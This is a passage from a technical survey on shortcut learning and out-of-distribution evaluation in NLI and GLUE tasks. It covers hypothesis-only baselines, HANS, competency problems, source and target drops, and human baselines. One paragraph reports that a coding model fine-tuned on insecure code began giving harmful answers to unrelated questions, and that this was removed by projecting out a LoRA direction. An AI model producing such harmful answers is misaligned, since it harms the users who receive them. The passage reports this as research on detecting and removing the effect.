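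### A cue in the data is not always a cue in use

If a model given only the hypothesis scores well, the hypothesis must contain a cue to the label. We need other evidence to know whether a model given both sentences uses that cue, because it could instead compare the hypothesis with the premise.

Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into "Easy" examples, which fastText had classified correctly, and "Hard" ones, which it had misclassified. The best of three NLI models scored 93.4% on SNLI's Easy examples and 72.7% on the Hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. But a model that used only fastText's rule would score 0% on the Hard examples, so a model that scores 72.7% must use a good deal of other information. The Hard examples may also be harder in other ways, so even a model that used no artefacts might score lower on them.

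A more direct method is to change the premise and leave the hypothesis, including its cue, unchanged. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a partial-input model labelled correctly and edited the context so that the correct label changed. Models trained on the full input often predicted the new label, even though the cue still favoured the old one. They tested only RoBERTa-base, on two datasets. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the method to more tasks and to in-context learning, and found that full-input models sometimes rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

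Román Jaimes built a similar test, using a language model to edit the premises. The two examples in each of its 468 pairs share a hypothesis but have different premises and different correct labels. A model that ignored the premise would give the same answer to both, so it would never get both right. ELECTRA got both right in 63.5% of pairs before any extra training, so it was clearly using the premise. But if its errors were independent and the edited examples were no harder than ordinary ones, its 89.4% accuracy on ordinary examples would imply getting both right in about 80% of pairs (0.894²). Partial reliance on cues would produce such a shortfall, but harder examples could too.

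A hypothesis-only baseline can also miss a shortcut that is present in the data. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes an artificial version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Together the two words identify the label, but neither does so alone. A model given both sentences can use the code words to predict every label correctly, while premise-only and hypothesis-only baselines stay at chance. Word overlap is a real cue of this kind, since it exists only between two sentences. The hypothesis-only baseline detected no cues in SICK, for example, although earlier researchers had shown that word overlap and negation were highly predictive there.

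### HANS

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, a challenge set that tests for three overlap-based shortcuts a model might learn instead of inference. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of BERT-base, fine-tuned on MNLI, on examples where each shortcut gives the right answer and on examples where it gives the wrong one.

| Heuristic | Rule | Example where it fails | BERT, rule right | BERT, rule wrong |
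|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The premise entails any hypothesis made from its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | The premise entails any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | The premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

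MNLI's training set gave good reason to expect models to learn these rules. It contains 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these by treating the missing negation as a sign of contradiction, and still rely on lexical overlap elsewhere.

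HANS has ten templates for each heuristic. Five produce examples where the heuristic works and five produce examples where it fails. One template for the subsequence heuristic has the form

The N₁ P the N₂ V. → The N₂ V.

where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. McCoy and colleagues generated 1,000 examples from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that make plausible sentences in any combination, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being odd. They also used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI in the relevant constructions. HANS has only two labels, so they merged the models' predictions in the usual way.

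BERT scored 84% on MNLI. The mean of its six HANS figures in the table is 54.7%, close to the 50% expected by chance, because it answered "entailment" almost every time, not because it guessed at random. Where the heuristics fail and "entailment" is the wrong answer, it got 0% of the examples that swap subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". It did best, at 50%, on clauses introduced by words like "if" and "unless". Three older models did even worse on most of the examples where the heuristics fail.

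People did not make the same errors as the models. Online workers averaged 76% on a sample of HANS, with similar accuracy on entailed (75%) and non-entailed (77%) examples. Their average was below the 92% human accuracy that Nangia and Bowman had measured on MNLI, but three linguists averaged 97% on HANS. The workers' scores exclude the 105 of 200 participants who failed simple control questions, so they reflect fairly careful reading.

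### How much does HANS prove?

One objection is that HANS tests unusual grammar as well as overlap. Keeping the overlap while changing the label required constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences that begin with "probably". *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares HANS with MNLI examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words appear in the premise. A model that strictly followed the overlap rule would fail on the non-entailed examples in both datasets. RoBERTa-large got 56.2% of them right in HANS and 93.6% in MNLI, while BERT-base got 12.9% and 82.5%.

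The comparison may overcorrect. The MNLI examples are in distribution and contain MNLI's other artefacts. If many of them involve negation, as half of the 261 counterexamples do, a model could get them right by using the negation shortcut. The high MNLI scores rule out a blanket rule that overlap means entailment, but not a rule such as "overlap means entailment unless there is a negation".

A second objection is that MNLI and HANS use different labelling conventions. MNLI's workers wrote what seemed true to them, whereas HANS requires strict entailment. A reader who trusts the tourists might infer from "The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker" that the lawyer saw the banker, but HANS labels this non-entailment. The difference could explain some of BERT's errors on such sentences, where it scored 22%. It can't explain the errors on subject–object swaps, because mentioning an artist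 doesn't imply that the artist mentioned you under any reasonable convention.

McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to the MNLI training set, an increase of about 8%. BERT then scored 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%. So BERT could make these distinctions, but MNLI alone had provided too little training signal for it to learn them. McCoy and colleagues left open how many added examples it would take.

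BERT might have scored 100% by memorising the templates rather than learning inference. To check, the researchers withheld six templates at a time from training and tested on those. BERT got 100% on withheld subject–object swaps but only 10% on pairs like "The managers heard the secretary resigned" and "The managers heard the secretary". It seems to have learned a new shortcut for passives. When the training data included only entailed passives or only non-entailed ones, it got 0% of the other kind right. On a separate set of sentences with comparatives, the extra training raised accuracy on non-entailed examples from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones.

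Pretraining also affects HANS scores. In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), BERT-base averaged about 52% on HANS and RoBERTa-base 74% after fine-tuning on MNLI without HANS-like examples, though scores also vary between runs of the same fine-tuning. The original result is therefore good evidence about BERT trained on MNLI but much weaker evidence about fine-tuned models in general.

### Is every single-word cue an artefact?

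HANS starts from a list of suspected shortcuts. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a rule that needs no such list. They argue that in a language understanding task, no single word should carry information about the label, because other words can always reverse its effect. "Amazing" usually signals praise, but not after "far from". They define a competency problem as one where, for every feature xᵢ,

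p(y | xᵢ) is uniform over the labels y,

and they treat any departure from this as spurious.

A simple model of biased writing shows how departures arise. In a task with two labels, suppose that a writer who thinks of a negative example containing "amazing" discards it with probability r and starts again, but keeps every positive example. For each positive example with the word, 1 − r negative ones survive, so the share of positives among examples with the word is

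1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

With no bias this is 50%, and if r is 0.5 it is 67%. Collecting more data from the same writers will not bring the figure back to 50%, and will only make the difference easier to detect.

The test for an artefact compares the observed share p̂ of a label, among n occurrences of a word, with the share p₀ expected if the word were uninformative:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

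Gardner and colleagues applied this test to about 28,000 words in SNLI, with p₀ = 1/3 and a strict correction for the number of tests, which requires a z of about 5. A word that occurs 100 times would need to appear with one label 57% of the time to qualify, but one that occurs 10,000 times would need only 36%. Very ordinary words qualified, including "for" and "to" for neutral and "there" and "near" for entailment.

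Fine-tuned models learn some of these associations. Gardner's team gave models one-word inputs and compared the 50 words with the highest z for each label with the 50 lowest. In a model trained on SNLI, the high-z words raised the probability of their label by 14.7 percentage points more than the low-z words did for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. In a model trained on RTE, which has far less data, the difference for entailment was 2.2 points. As the researchers acknowledge, one-word inputs are very unnatural, and a model may treat the same words differently in a sentence.

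A phrase can be significantly associated with a label without being much use for predicting it. In Román Jaimes's counts for SNLI, the phrase "man is" occurs 56,721 times, 36% of them in contradictions. Its z-score is about 13, compared with about 60 for "nobody is". A score of 13 is far above the threshold, but "man is" barely helps anyone guess the label.

### Three replies

In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) accept that single words can mislead but argue that balancing them does not solve the problem. In their example, a training set of four phrases labels "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set passes Gardner's test. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and may then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". One could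 also balance pairs of words, then triples, and so on, but balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn.

They also consider some of these correlations desirable. People are usually happy to receive a gift, and a reader with no other information should assume so. Balancing a dataset to eliminate this correlation would remove knowledge that readers need, because most texts leave much of their context unstated.

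Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, distinguishes whether a word predicts the label from whether changing the word would change the label, two properties that Gardner's definition does not separate. Suppose reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi. "Pizza" then predicts praise, but replacing it with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" does not change the sentiment. This correlation is worth removing because reviewers elsewhere might prefer sushi. "Delicious" also predicts praise, but replacing it can change the sentiment.

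For no word to predict a review's label, half of the positive reviews would have to use phrases like "wasn't disappointing", and half of the negative ones phrases like "wasn't delicious". Real text isn't like this, so almost every word will correlate with some label. Eisenstein concludes that researchers can't identify a harmful shortcut from the correlation alone and also need knowledge of the task.

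Joshi and colleagues turn a similar distinction into two probabilities. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature were replaced. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. A director's name in a film review has low PN and low PS, so a good model should ignore it. "Not" has high PN for contradiction but low PS, so a good model has to use it together with the rest of the sentence. They define a feature's spuriousness as 1 − PS, which makes both features spurious even though only the name is irrelevant to the label.

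Part of the disagreement is about the purpose of the test. Gardner and colleagues grant that using "amazing" helps to classify film reviews accurately, but they object to counting it as evidence that a machine understands language. Their test is a good way for someone reading an OOD score to find correlations a model might be misusing. But it labels too many correlations as spurious to show which ones the model is misusing, so finding that out takes an experiment on the model.

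### Finding shortcuts automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava combine the two steps in *UNMASK*. A language model reads unlabelled examples and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any input. For MNLI it produced 625 candidates. The researchers removed duplicates and faulty code, tested whether each remaining pattern was associated with a label, repeated the test on separate data, and kept ten.

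They then checked whether fine-tuned models depended on the patterns. One language model edited examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct label, and another checked the edits. They counted a pattern as used if removing it reliably lowered the classifier's probability for the associated label. BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Removing the pattern "premise and hypothesis share more than two words" had the largest effect, lowering the probability of entailment by 15.0 points on average. Removing negation from the hypothesis lowered the probability of contradiction by 7.9 points.

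The tenth pattern pairs a word like "always" in the premise with a word like "never" in the hypothesis. It had the strongest association in the data, with the odds of contradiction ten times as high when it was present. Neither model met the test's criterion for using it. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a model won't necessarily use a strong correlation in the data. But they also report an average fall of 7.4 points after removing the pattern, more than for two of the patterns that BERT did use. Only 1% of contradictions contain it, so the test may have had too few examples to confirm a real effect.

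On sentiment data, the method found many strongly predictive words, such as "stupid" and "superb", but no dependence on any of those it could test. This fits the replies to Gardner, since such words are part of what the task measures. The finding is narrow, though, because an edit that removes "superb" and keeps the review positive usually replaces it with other praise, so the test can't show whether the model simply counts positive words.

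The method can only find patterns that fit into a short piece of code, so it misses differences in style or topic. Edits can also change more than the intended pattern, and the researchers removed patterns together when they occurred together, so the measured effect of each pattern is an upper limit. In a manual check of 100 edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for shortcuts in the weights instead of the text. They use LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that learns a restricted change ΔW to each weight matrix, and take the strongest single direction in ΔW (its top pair of singular vectors, u and v) as the suspected shortcut. To test it, they repeat the fine-tuning and subtract that direction from every gradient g:

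g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ.

When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a coding model on insecure code, it also began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Repeating the training with the direction removed eliminated these answers, and the model kept 98% of its performance on the coding task. The method assumes that one consistent factor runs through the training data and affects the weights more than the task does. That is plausible for a dataset with a single slant, but MNLI has many weak cues that point to different labels. The researchers did not test the method on tasks like those in GLUE.

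### Why other test sets can share the same artefacts

In a random split, the same workers write the training and test examples under the same instructions. If 90% of the training hypotheses containing a certain word are contradictions, then about 90% of the test hypotheses containing it will be too, and a model that predicts contradiction whenever it sees the word will do equally well on both sets. Testing only on examples from workers who wrote none of the training data helps detect reliance on individual workers' habits, and *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) lists testing on unseen annotators among the standard ways to check whether a model uses a cue. But this doesn't detect reliance on habits that all the workers picked up from the same guidelines.

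An OOD set exposes a shortcut only if the link between cue and label is weaker or different there, and a change of topic or genre may leave that link intact. MNLI and SNLI differ greatly in content, but workers wrote the hypotheses for both in the same way. The MNLI-trained model in the BOSS study lost only about two points on SNLI. This small drop might reflect real skill at inference, shared artefacts or both, and we can't tell which from the two scores alone.

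Even a dataset collected to defeat models can share cues with older ones. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on only the hypotheses of Adversarial NLI. It scored 47.0% on SNLI and 51.9% on the matched section of MNLI, far above the 34–35% from always guessing the most common label, so some of the cues in the hypotheses also predict labels in the older datasets. On the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, the hypothesis-only model scored 42.6% and 41.5%, and a model given both premise and hypothesis did hardly better, at 43.3% and 43.0%.

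Replacing crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers also do better than always guessing the most common label on NLI examples written by three language models. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on those of the other two than on SNLI, which suggests that the three models' hypotheses share patterns that SNLI lacks. GPT-4's examples also seem to contain some of SNLI's artefacts. If both the training set and the OOD set came from language models, a shortcut could easily work on both.

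## Does a lower score out of distribution show a failure to generalise?

A lower score out of distribution is evidence of poor transfer only to the extent that other differences between the test sets do not explain it. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a T5 model that scored 89.40% on MNLI and 36.19% on Adversarial NLI (ANLI), close to the 33.3% expected from random guessing. An almost complete failure to transfer would explain the drop, but the ANLI examples might also be harder, so that even a model trained on them would do badly. Some of their labels might be wrong, their annotators might have followed different conventions, or the labels might occur in different proportions.

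### Source drop and target drop

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, argue that researchers need three scores to interpret a fall, not two. Let S be the domain that supplies the training data and T the new domain. Then SS is the score of a model trained and tested on S, ST is the score of that model on T, and TT is the score of a model trained and tested on T. The two drops are

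source drop = SS − ST and target drop = TT − ST.

Most studies report only the source drop, which needs no training data from the new domain. The difference between the two drops is SS − TT, a rough measure of how much harder the new domain is:

source drop = target drop + (SS − TT).

Suppose a model trained on domain A scores 90 there and 75 on both B and C, a source drop of 15 points each time. If a model trained on B scores 80 on B, the target drop is only 5, and the other 10 points reflect B's difficulty. If a model trained on C scores 70 on C, the target drop is −5, because the model trained on A does better on C than the one trained on C. This can happen when a domain is so hard that a model learns little from its examples. A source drop can also hide a problem. If the model trained on C scores 80 on A, it does 10 points better there than on C, but 10 points worse than the model trained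 on A.

The target drop can still reflect a labelling convention specific to the new domain, because a model trained in that domain can learn the convention from the labels, while a model trained elsewhere cannot. Hard examples and random labelling errors mostly cancel out, since they lower TT and ST alike.

| Reason for the lower score | Effect on TT | Effect on ST | Part of the target drop? |
|---|---|---|---|
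| Harder examples | Falls | Falls | Mostly not |
| Random labelling errors | Falls | Falls | Mostly not |
| Other labelling conventions | Little | Falls | Yes |
| Other label proportions | Little, or rises | Often falls | Partly |
| Poor transfer | None | Falls | Yes |

TT also depends on the amount of training data in the new domain. RTE has only 2,500 training examples. Nangia and Bowman report that BERT-large scored 70.1% on it, while BigBird, a version of BERT trained on several sentence-pair tasks at once, scored 85.1%. A study that used 70.1% as TT would understate what a model can achieve on RTE, and might find little or no target drop for that reason alone.

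### Results from 14,000 domain shifts

To compute both drops, Calderon and colleagues needed to train and test models on every domain. They assembled seven tasks with five or six domains each. For NLI, the domains are five of MNLI's genres, with 50,000 training examples per genre. All domains of a task have the same amount of training data, and in the classification tasks they also have the same label proportions. They compared 21 models, 12 fine-tuned and nine using in-context learning, on more than 14,000 shifts.

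The table shows F1 scores for RoBERTa-large on the first four tasks. For the other three, which involve writing text, it shows how similar T5-large's output is to a reference text. The last column gives R², the share of the variation in source drops explained by differences in difficulty (SS − TT), averaged over the fine-tuned models.

| Task | Mean ID score | Mean OOD score | Worst source drop | Worst target drop | R² |
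|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 95.8 | 92.8 | 13.9 | 19.8 | 0.34 |
| NLI | 89.3 | 87.8 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.83 |
| Sentiment about specific features | 73.3 | 49.4 | 35.3 | 32.4 | 0.27 |
| Question answering | 82.0 | 81.7 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| Question writing | 77.4 | 77.2 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| Summarisation | 62.4 | 61.4 | 4.6 | 2.6 | 0.95 |
| Title writing | 66.5 | 65.2 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 0.92 |

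Calderon and colleagues conclude that a large source drop often reflects a move to a harder domain. In five of the seven tasks, difficulty accounts for at least three-quarters of the variation. For NLI, a model's score on a new genre had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the score of a model trained on that genre, but −0.28 with its own score on the genre it was trained on. A model's score on its training genre was therefore a poor guide to its score on other genres.

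But R² can be high even if difficulty did not cause most of each drop. If every model lost the same 20 points to poor transfer in every shift, R² would be 1, because only difficulty would vary. The two sentiment tasks had the largest average losses, 3.0 and 23.9 points, and the lowest R², so difficulty explained the drops best in tasks where models transferred well.

The signs of the drops support this reading. In most tasks, both drops were positive for more than half of the shifts when models were fine-tuned, so a model trained on another domain usually did worse than one trained on the target domain. Some shifts had a positive source drop but a negative target drop, so the difficulty of the target domain could explain the whole fall in score. These cases were less common and appeared in about half of the tasks.

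Averaging over all pairs of domains also removes the effect of difficulty. If each domain is the source as often as it is the target, SS and TT have the same mean, so the average source drop equals the average target drop. A challenge set is used only as a target, so its difficulty does not average out. Calderon and colleagues therefore argue that studies based on challenge sets and source drops overstate the problem.

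Their own benchmark may understate it, because they chose mainly changes of topic and tried to avoid changes in annotation guidelines. Most OOD test sets for GLUE tasks come from separate datasets with their own guidelines. Their two sentiment tasks, which had the largest average losses, also combine separate datasets, so some of those losses could come from differences in guidelines.

The researchers also tested the effect of label proportions. In the main question-answering experiment, 20% of the questions in every domain had no answer. When they restored the original proportions, which ranged from 5% to 40%, RoBERTa-large's average drop rose only from 0.3 to 0.5 points, but its worst source drop rose from 6.0 to 13.7 points and its worst target drop from 2.5 to 10.6. A change in label proportions can therefore produce a large drop for one pair of datasets even if it barely affects the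 average.

The source drop can be very misleading for in-context learning, where a shift means that the prompt examples come from a different domain than the test item. If those examples had no effect on a model, ST would equal TT, and the source drop would come entirely from the difference in difficulty between the domains. GPT-3.5 came close to this on sentiment. Its source drop was 10.0 points for one pair of domains, but its target drop was not above zero for any pair.

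### From MNLI to ANLI

To find a target drop for the T5 model at the start of this section, we need the score of a model trained on ANLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested a RoBERTa-large that Nie and colleagues had trained on ANLI, MNLI and two other datasets. It averaged 56.1% over the three ANLI rounds. With this as TT,

source drop = 89.4 − 36.2 = 53.2 points,

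target drop = 56.1 − 36.2 = 19.9 points.

On these figures, ANLI's greater difficulty accounts for 33.3 points, or 63% of the source drop. The calculation only illustrates the method, though, because T5 and RoBERTa are different models with different pretraining.

Nie and colleagues trained one RoBERTa model on SNLI and MNLI and another on ANLI alone, which allows a fairer comparison. The ANLI scores below are averages over the three rounds, weighted by the number of test examples in each.

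| Training → test | SS | ST | TT | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI → ANLI | 90.8 | 31.1 | 51.9 | 59.7 | 20.8 |
| ANLI → MNLI | 51.9 | 86.3 | 90.8 | −34.4 | 4.5 |

RoBERTa scores 60 points lower on ANLI than on MNLI when trained on MNLI, and 34 points higher on MNLI than on ANLI when trained on ANLI. The target drops are both positive and suggest a moderate loss in one direction and a small one in the other. The source drops alone would suggest that models trained on MNLI are fragile and that models trained on ANLI do better out of distribution than in distribution. The ANLI model reached its MNLI score with about 163,000 training examples, compared with 943,000 for the other model.

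Even the target drop of 20.8 points is hard to interpret. The second and third rounds consist of examples that had fooled RoBERTa models, which lowers ST to below chance. ANLI also has its own artefacts. On the second round, the model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 25.4%, while a RoBERTa trained on only ANLI's hypotheses scored 42.6%. That difference of 17.2 points is almost as large as the round's target drop of 17.9 points. Most of the advantage of training on ANLI could therefore come from learning its artefacts rather than from better inference.

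Difficulty also depends on the model. A language expert who examined 500 examples from each round found only 3–4% ambiguous or debatable, so bad labels cannot explain why RoBERTa did so poorly. Newer models do much better. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report that Qwen3.8-27B, without fine-tuning, scored 75.2% on ANLI and 88.9% on MNLI. Grok 4.7, which reasons before it answers, scored 77.9% on ANLI and 71.8% on MNLI, so ANLI does not seem to be the harder dataset for that model, though it was tested on only 400 examples per task.

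### Labelling conventions and disagreement

Labelling conventions can be hard to see, as in QQP, the dataset of paired Quora questions. Nangia and Bowman's annotators reached an F1 of 59.5 on it after seeing 20 examples, while BERT reached 72.1 after training on 364,000. Nangia and Bowman could not find the original annotators' instructions and struggled to write short ones that matched the labels. On the examples where all five of their annotators agreed, the gap shrank from 12.6 to 3.9 points. This suggests that much of BERT's lead came from learning the dataset's own standard for "duplicate", which other paraphrase datasets may not share.

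People also disagree under the same instructions, and this limits any system's score. Let p(y | x) be the share of annotators who would give label y to example x. If each test label is the choice of one annotator, the highest accuracy that any system can expect is

ceiling = the mean over x of max_y p(y | x).

Suppose annotators split 60–40 on a fifth of the examples in one dataset and agree on the rest. If each test label is one annotator's choice, the accuracy ceiling is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 60% = 92%. If they split that way on half the examples in a second dataset, its ceiling is 80%, so a perfect system would lose 12 points between the first and the second. The ceilings are higher if the test labels are majority votes, which are easier to predict than one person's choice.

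Agreement does vary this much between NLI datasets. GLUE's RTE combines data from four competitions, for which Nangia and Bowman cite agreement rates of 80%, 89.2%, 87.8% and 97.0%. On MNLI, the majority vote of their five annotators agreed with the official label on 92.0% of matched and 92.8% of mismatched examples. When all five annotators chose the same label, these figures were 98.5% and 99.2%.

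BERT also made a disproportionate share of its MNLI errors on examples that annotators disagreed about. Its accuracy was 86.7% on the whole matched section and 96.4% on the examples where annotators were unanimous. On the mismatched section, the figures were 85.9% and 90.8%. These subsets are small because the annotators labelled at most 500 examples per task. Still, a fall in accuracy from one NLI dataset to another could partly reflect a larger share of disputed examples.

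Fine-tuned models score higher than the human annotators on QQP, MRPC and QNLI, so the human score is not the ceiling. They can do this because a model with enough training data can learn which answer the majority tends to give.

One remedy is to keep only examples that people agree on. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did this for 368 new NLI items, discarding any that a volunteer flagged or labelled differently from the intended answer. This raises the ceiling on scores but also removes borderline cases. A model that transfers badly may therefore score about the same when it moves from a dataset with many disputed labels to one with none.

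### Do people's scores fall too?

A human baseline can help separate poor transfer from difficulty and unfamiliar conventions. For GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues gave annotators basic instructions and a few examples from each GLUE task, then asked them to label 1,000 examples from each OOD dataset, so the annotators had to apply the task to new data, much as the models did. The annotators averaged 80.14%, compared with 74.62% for the best model, ELECTRA-large, and beat every fine-tuned model on five of the eight tasks.

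The size of the humans' lead is uncertain. Yang and colleagues say they were still adjusting the human scores for RTE, MRPC and QQP. Elsewhere in the paper they give different scores for these three tasks, which raise the human average to 81.3% and the lead from 5.5 to 6.7 points.

Yang and colleagues compare the OOD average with a human ID score of 87.10. This matches Nangia and Bowman's GLUE average, which came from different annotators and includes WNLI, a task that GLUE-X omits. Without WNLI, their average is 85.9. The table combines Nangia and Bowman's ID scores with the GLUE-X scores for five tasks, leaving out those that Yang and colleagues were still adjusting.

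| Task | People, ID → OOD | Drop | ELECTRA-large, ID → OOD | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.8 → 92.4 | 5.4 | 97.3 → 94.7 | 2.6 |
| MNLI | 92.0 → 84.1 | 7.9 | 89.3 → 76.9 | 12.4 |
| QNLI | 91.2 → 81.1 | 10.1 | 93.7 → 80.4 | 13.2 |
| STS-B | 92.7 → 80.3 | 12.4 | 88.1 → 81.1 | 6.9 |
| CoLA | 66.4 → 59.0 | 7.4 | 74.3 → 37.9 | 36.5 |

On QNLI, human scores fell more than half as much as ELECTRA's, so the converted news questions may be harder or noisier for anyone. On CoLA, human scores fell by 7.4 points and ELECTRA's by 36.5. People who have seen a few CoLA examples can evidently handle the Grammar Test's exam questions, so poor transfer is a more likely explanation for much of ELECTRA's drop. However, the annotators all had a degree in English or a PhD from an English-speaking country, and they may have known what examiners usually mark as wrong.

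Part of the drop in human scores could come from the change in method. Nangia and Bowman took the majority vote of five annotators, while Yang and colleagues used two annotators per example for all but one dataset. If each annotator is right 80% of the time on a two-label task and their errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. Annotators often make the same errors, so the actual advantage is smaller, but it still raises the human ID scores.

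Small samples also add uncertainty. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that human baselines are unreliable and points out that some SuperGLUE baselines used only 100 examples. At 90% accuracy, a baseline from 100 examples has a standard error of 3 percentage points.

### Absolute, relative and chance-corrected drops

One model can look more robust than another by absolute drop (ID − OOD) but less robust by relative drop ((ID − OOD) / ID). In GLUE-X, T5-small fell from 80.35 to 65.43 and T5-base from 85.92 to 70.05. T5-small had the smaller absolute drop, 14.9 points against 15.9, but the larger relative drop, 18.6% against 18.5%.

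Neither measure takes account of how well a model could do by guessing. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis study what happens when they damage the test inputs, for example by deleting all the nouns, and they report the share of above-chance performance that a model keeps. With OOD data in place of damaged inputs, and c as the accuracy expected by chance, the share that a model loses is

(ID − OOD) / (ID − c).

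The table shows all three measures for Yuan and colleagues' results on MNLI and ANLI, with c = 33.3%. Only T5-3B was fine-tuned on MNLI. LLaMA-7B's prompt included examples, and the prompts for the other two models had instructions but no examples.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B | 90.64 | 45.97 | 44.7 | 49.3% | 77.9% |
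| text-davinci-003 | 69.74 | 48.44 | 21.3 | 30.5% | 58.5% |
| T0-3B | 44.50 | 35.00 | 9.5 | 21.3% | 85.1% |
| LLaMA-7B | 39.81 | 33.50 | 6.3 | 15.9% | 97.4% |

LLaMA-7B is the most robust model by the absolute and relative measures, and T5-3B is the least. But LLaMA-7B's drop was small because it scored barely above chance on MNLI, and it lost nearly all of that margin. After correcting for chance, LLaMA-7B ranks last and text-davinci-003, which also has the highest ANLI score, ranks first.

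The correction is unreliable when a model's ID score is close to chance, because the denominator is small and an error of a point or two can change the result greatly. It also gives losses of more than 100% when the OOD score is below chance. Nie and colleagues' RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MNLI, scored 22.1% on ANLI's third round, a loss of 120%. None of the three measures compares a model's OOD accuracy with what is typical for models with the same ID accuracy, as effective robustness does. For choosing a model to use on the new data, the OOD score matters more than any measure of the drop. T5-3B, for example, scores 12.5 points higher on ANLI than LLaMA-7B despite its large drop.

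## Does in-distribution accuracy predict out-of-distribution accuracy?

Models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually have higher out-of-distribution accuracy too. For some pairs of test sets, one score nearly determines the other. The relationship is weak, nonlinear or even inverse for other pairs, including several of the NLI pairs that researchers use with GLUE.

### Accuracy on the line

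The strongest evidence for a regular relationship comes from image models. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each model's OOD accuracy against its ID accuracy. One of their dataset pairs was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-10.2, a later re-creation of it. For this pair, a straight line explained 99.7% of the variation in OOD accuracy among 1,060 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

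The line is straightest after a change of axes. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a gain from 98% to 99%, which halves the errors, means more than a gain from 50% to 51%. The probit transform Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches the scale near its ends. It turns 50% into 0, 84.1% into 1 and 97.7% into 2, and makes the step from 98% to 99% about eleven times as long as the step from 50% to 51%. The fitted line is

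Φ⁻¹(acc(f, Q)) = a Φ⁻¹(acc(f, P)) + b,

where a is the slope and b the offset.

Miller and colleagues show how such a line could arise in a simple case. Suppose the inputs with label y, which is 1 or −1, form a round Gaussian cloud centred on yμ with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ answers with the sign of θ·x, and its accuracy satisfies

Φ⁻¹(acc(f, P)) = θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖).

Now let the shift change μ to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and σ to γσ. Substituting these gives

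Φ⁻¹(acc(f, Q)) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc(f, P)) + (β/γσ) (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖).

In many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given θ, so the last term is close to zero. All linear classifiers then fall near one line with slope α/γ.

The derivation requires Δ to be independent of the models. If an adversary picks the direction after seeing the models, the last term can be large and differ from model to model. Adversarial NLI (ANLI) comes close to this, since its writers searched for inputs that particular models misclassified. Independence can also fail if the pretraining data contain information about the shift.

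The linear relationship between ID and OOD accuracy did not hold on every image dataset. In Camelyon17, models look for tumours in tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies ranging from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%.

### Evidence from question answering

Fairly straight lines also appear in language tasks. In SQuAD, the dataset behind GLUE's QNLI task, a model answers questions by marking words in a Wikipedia passage. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated SQuAD's collection procedure on four sources of text and ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new test sets. The table gives F1 scores without a probit transform.

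| Source of new test set | Average drop, models | Average drop, people | Slope of line | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | – | 0.92 | 0.99 |
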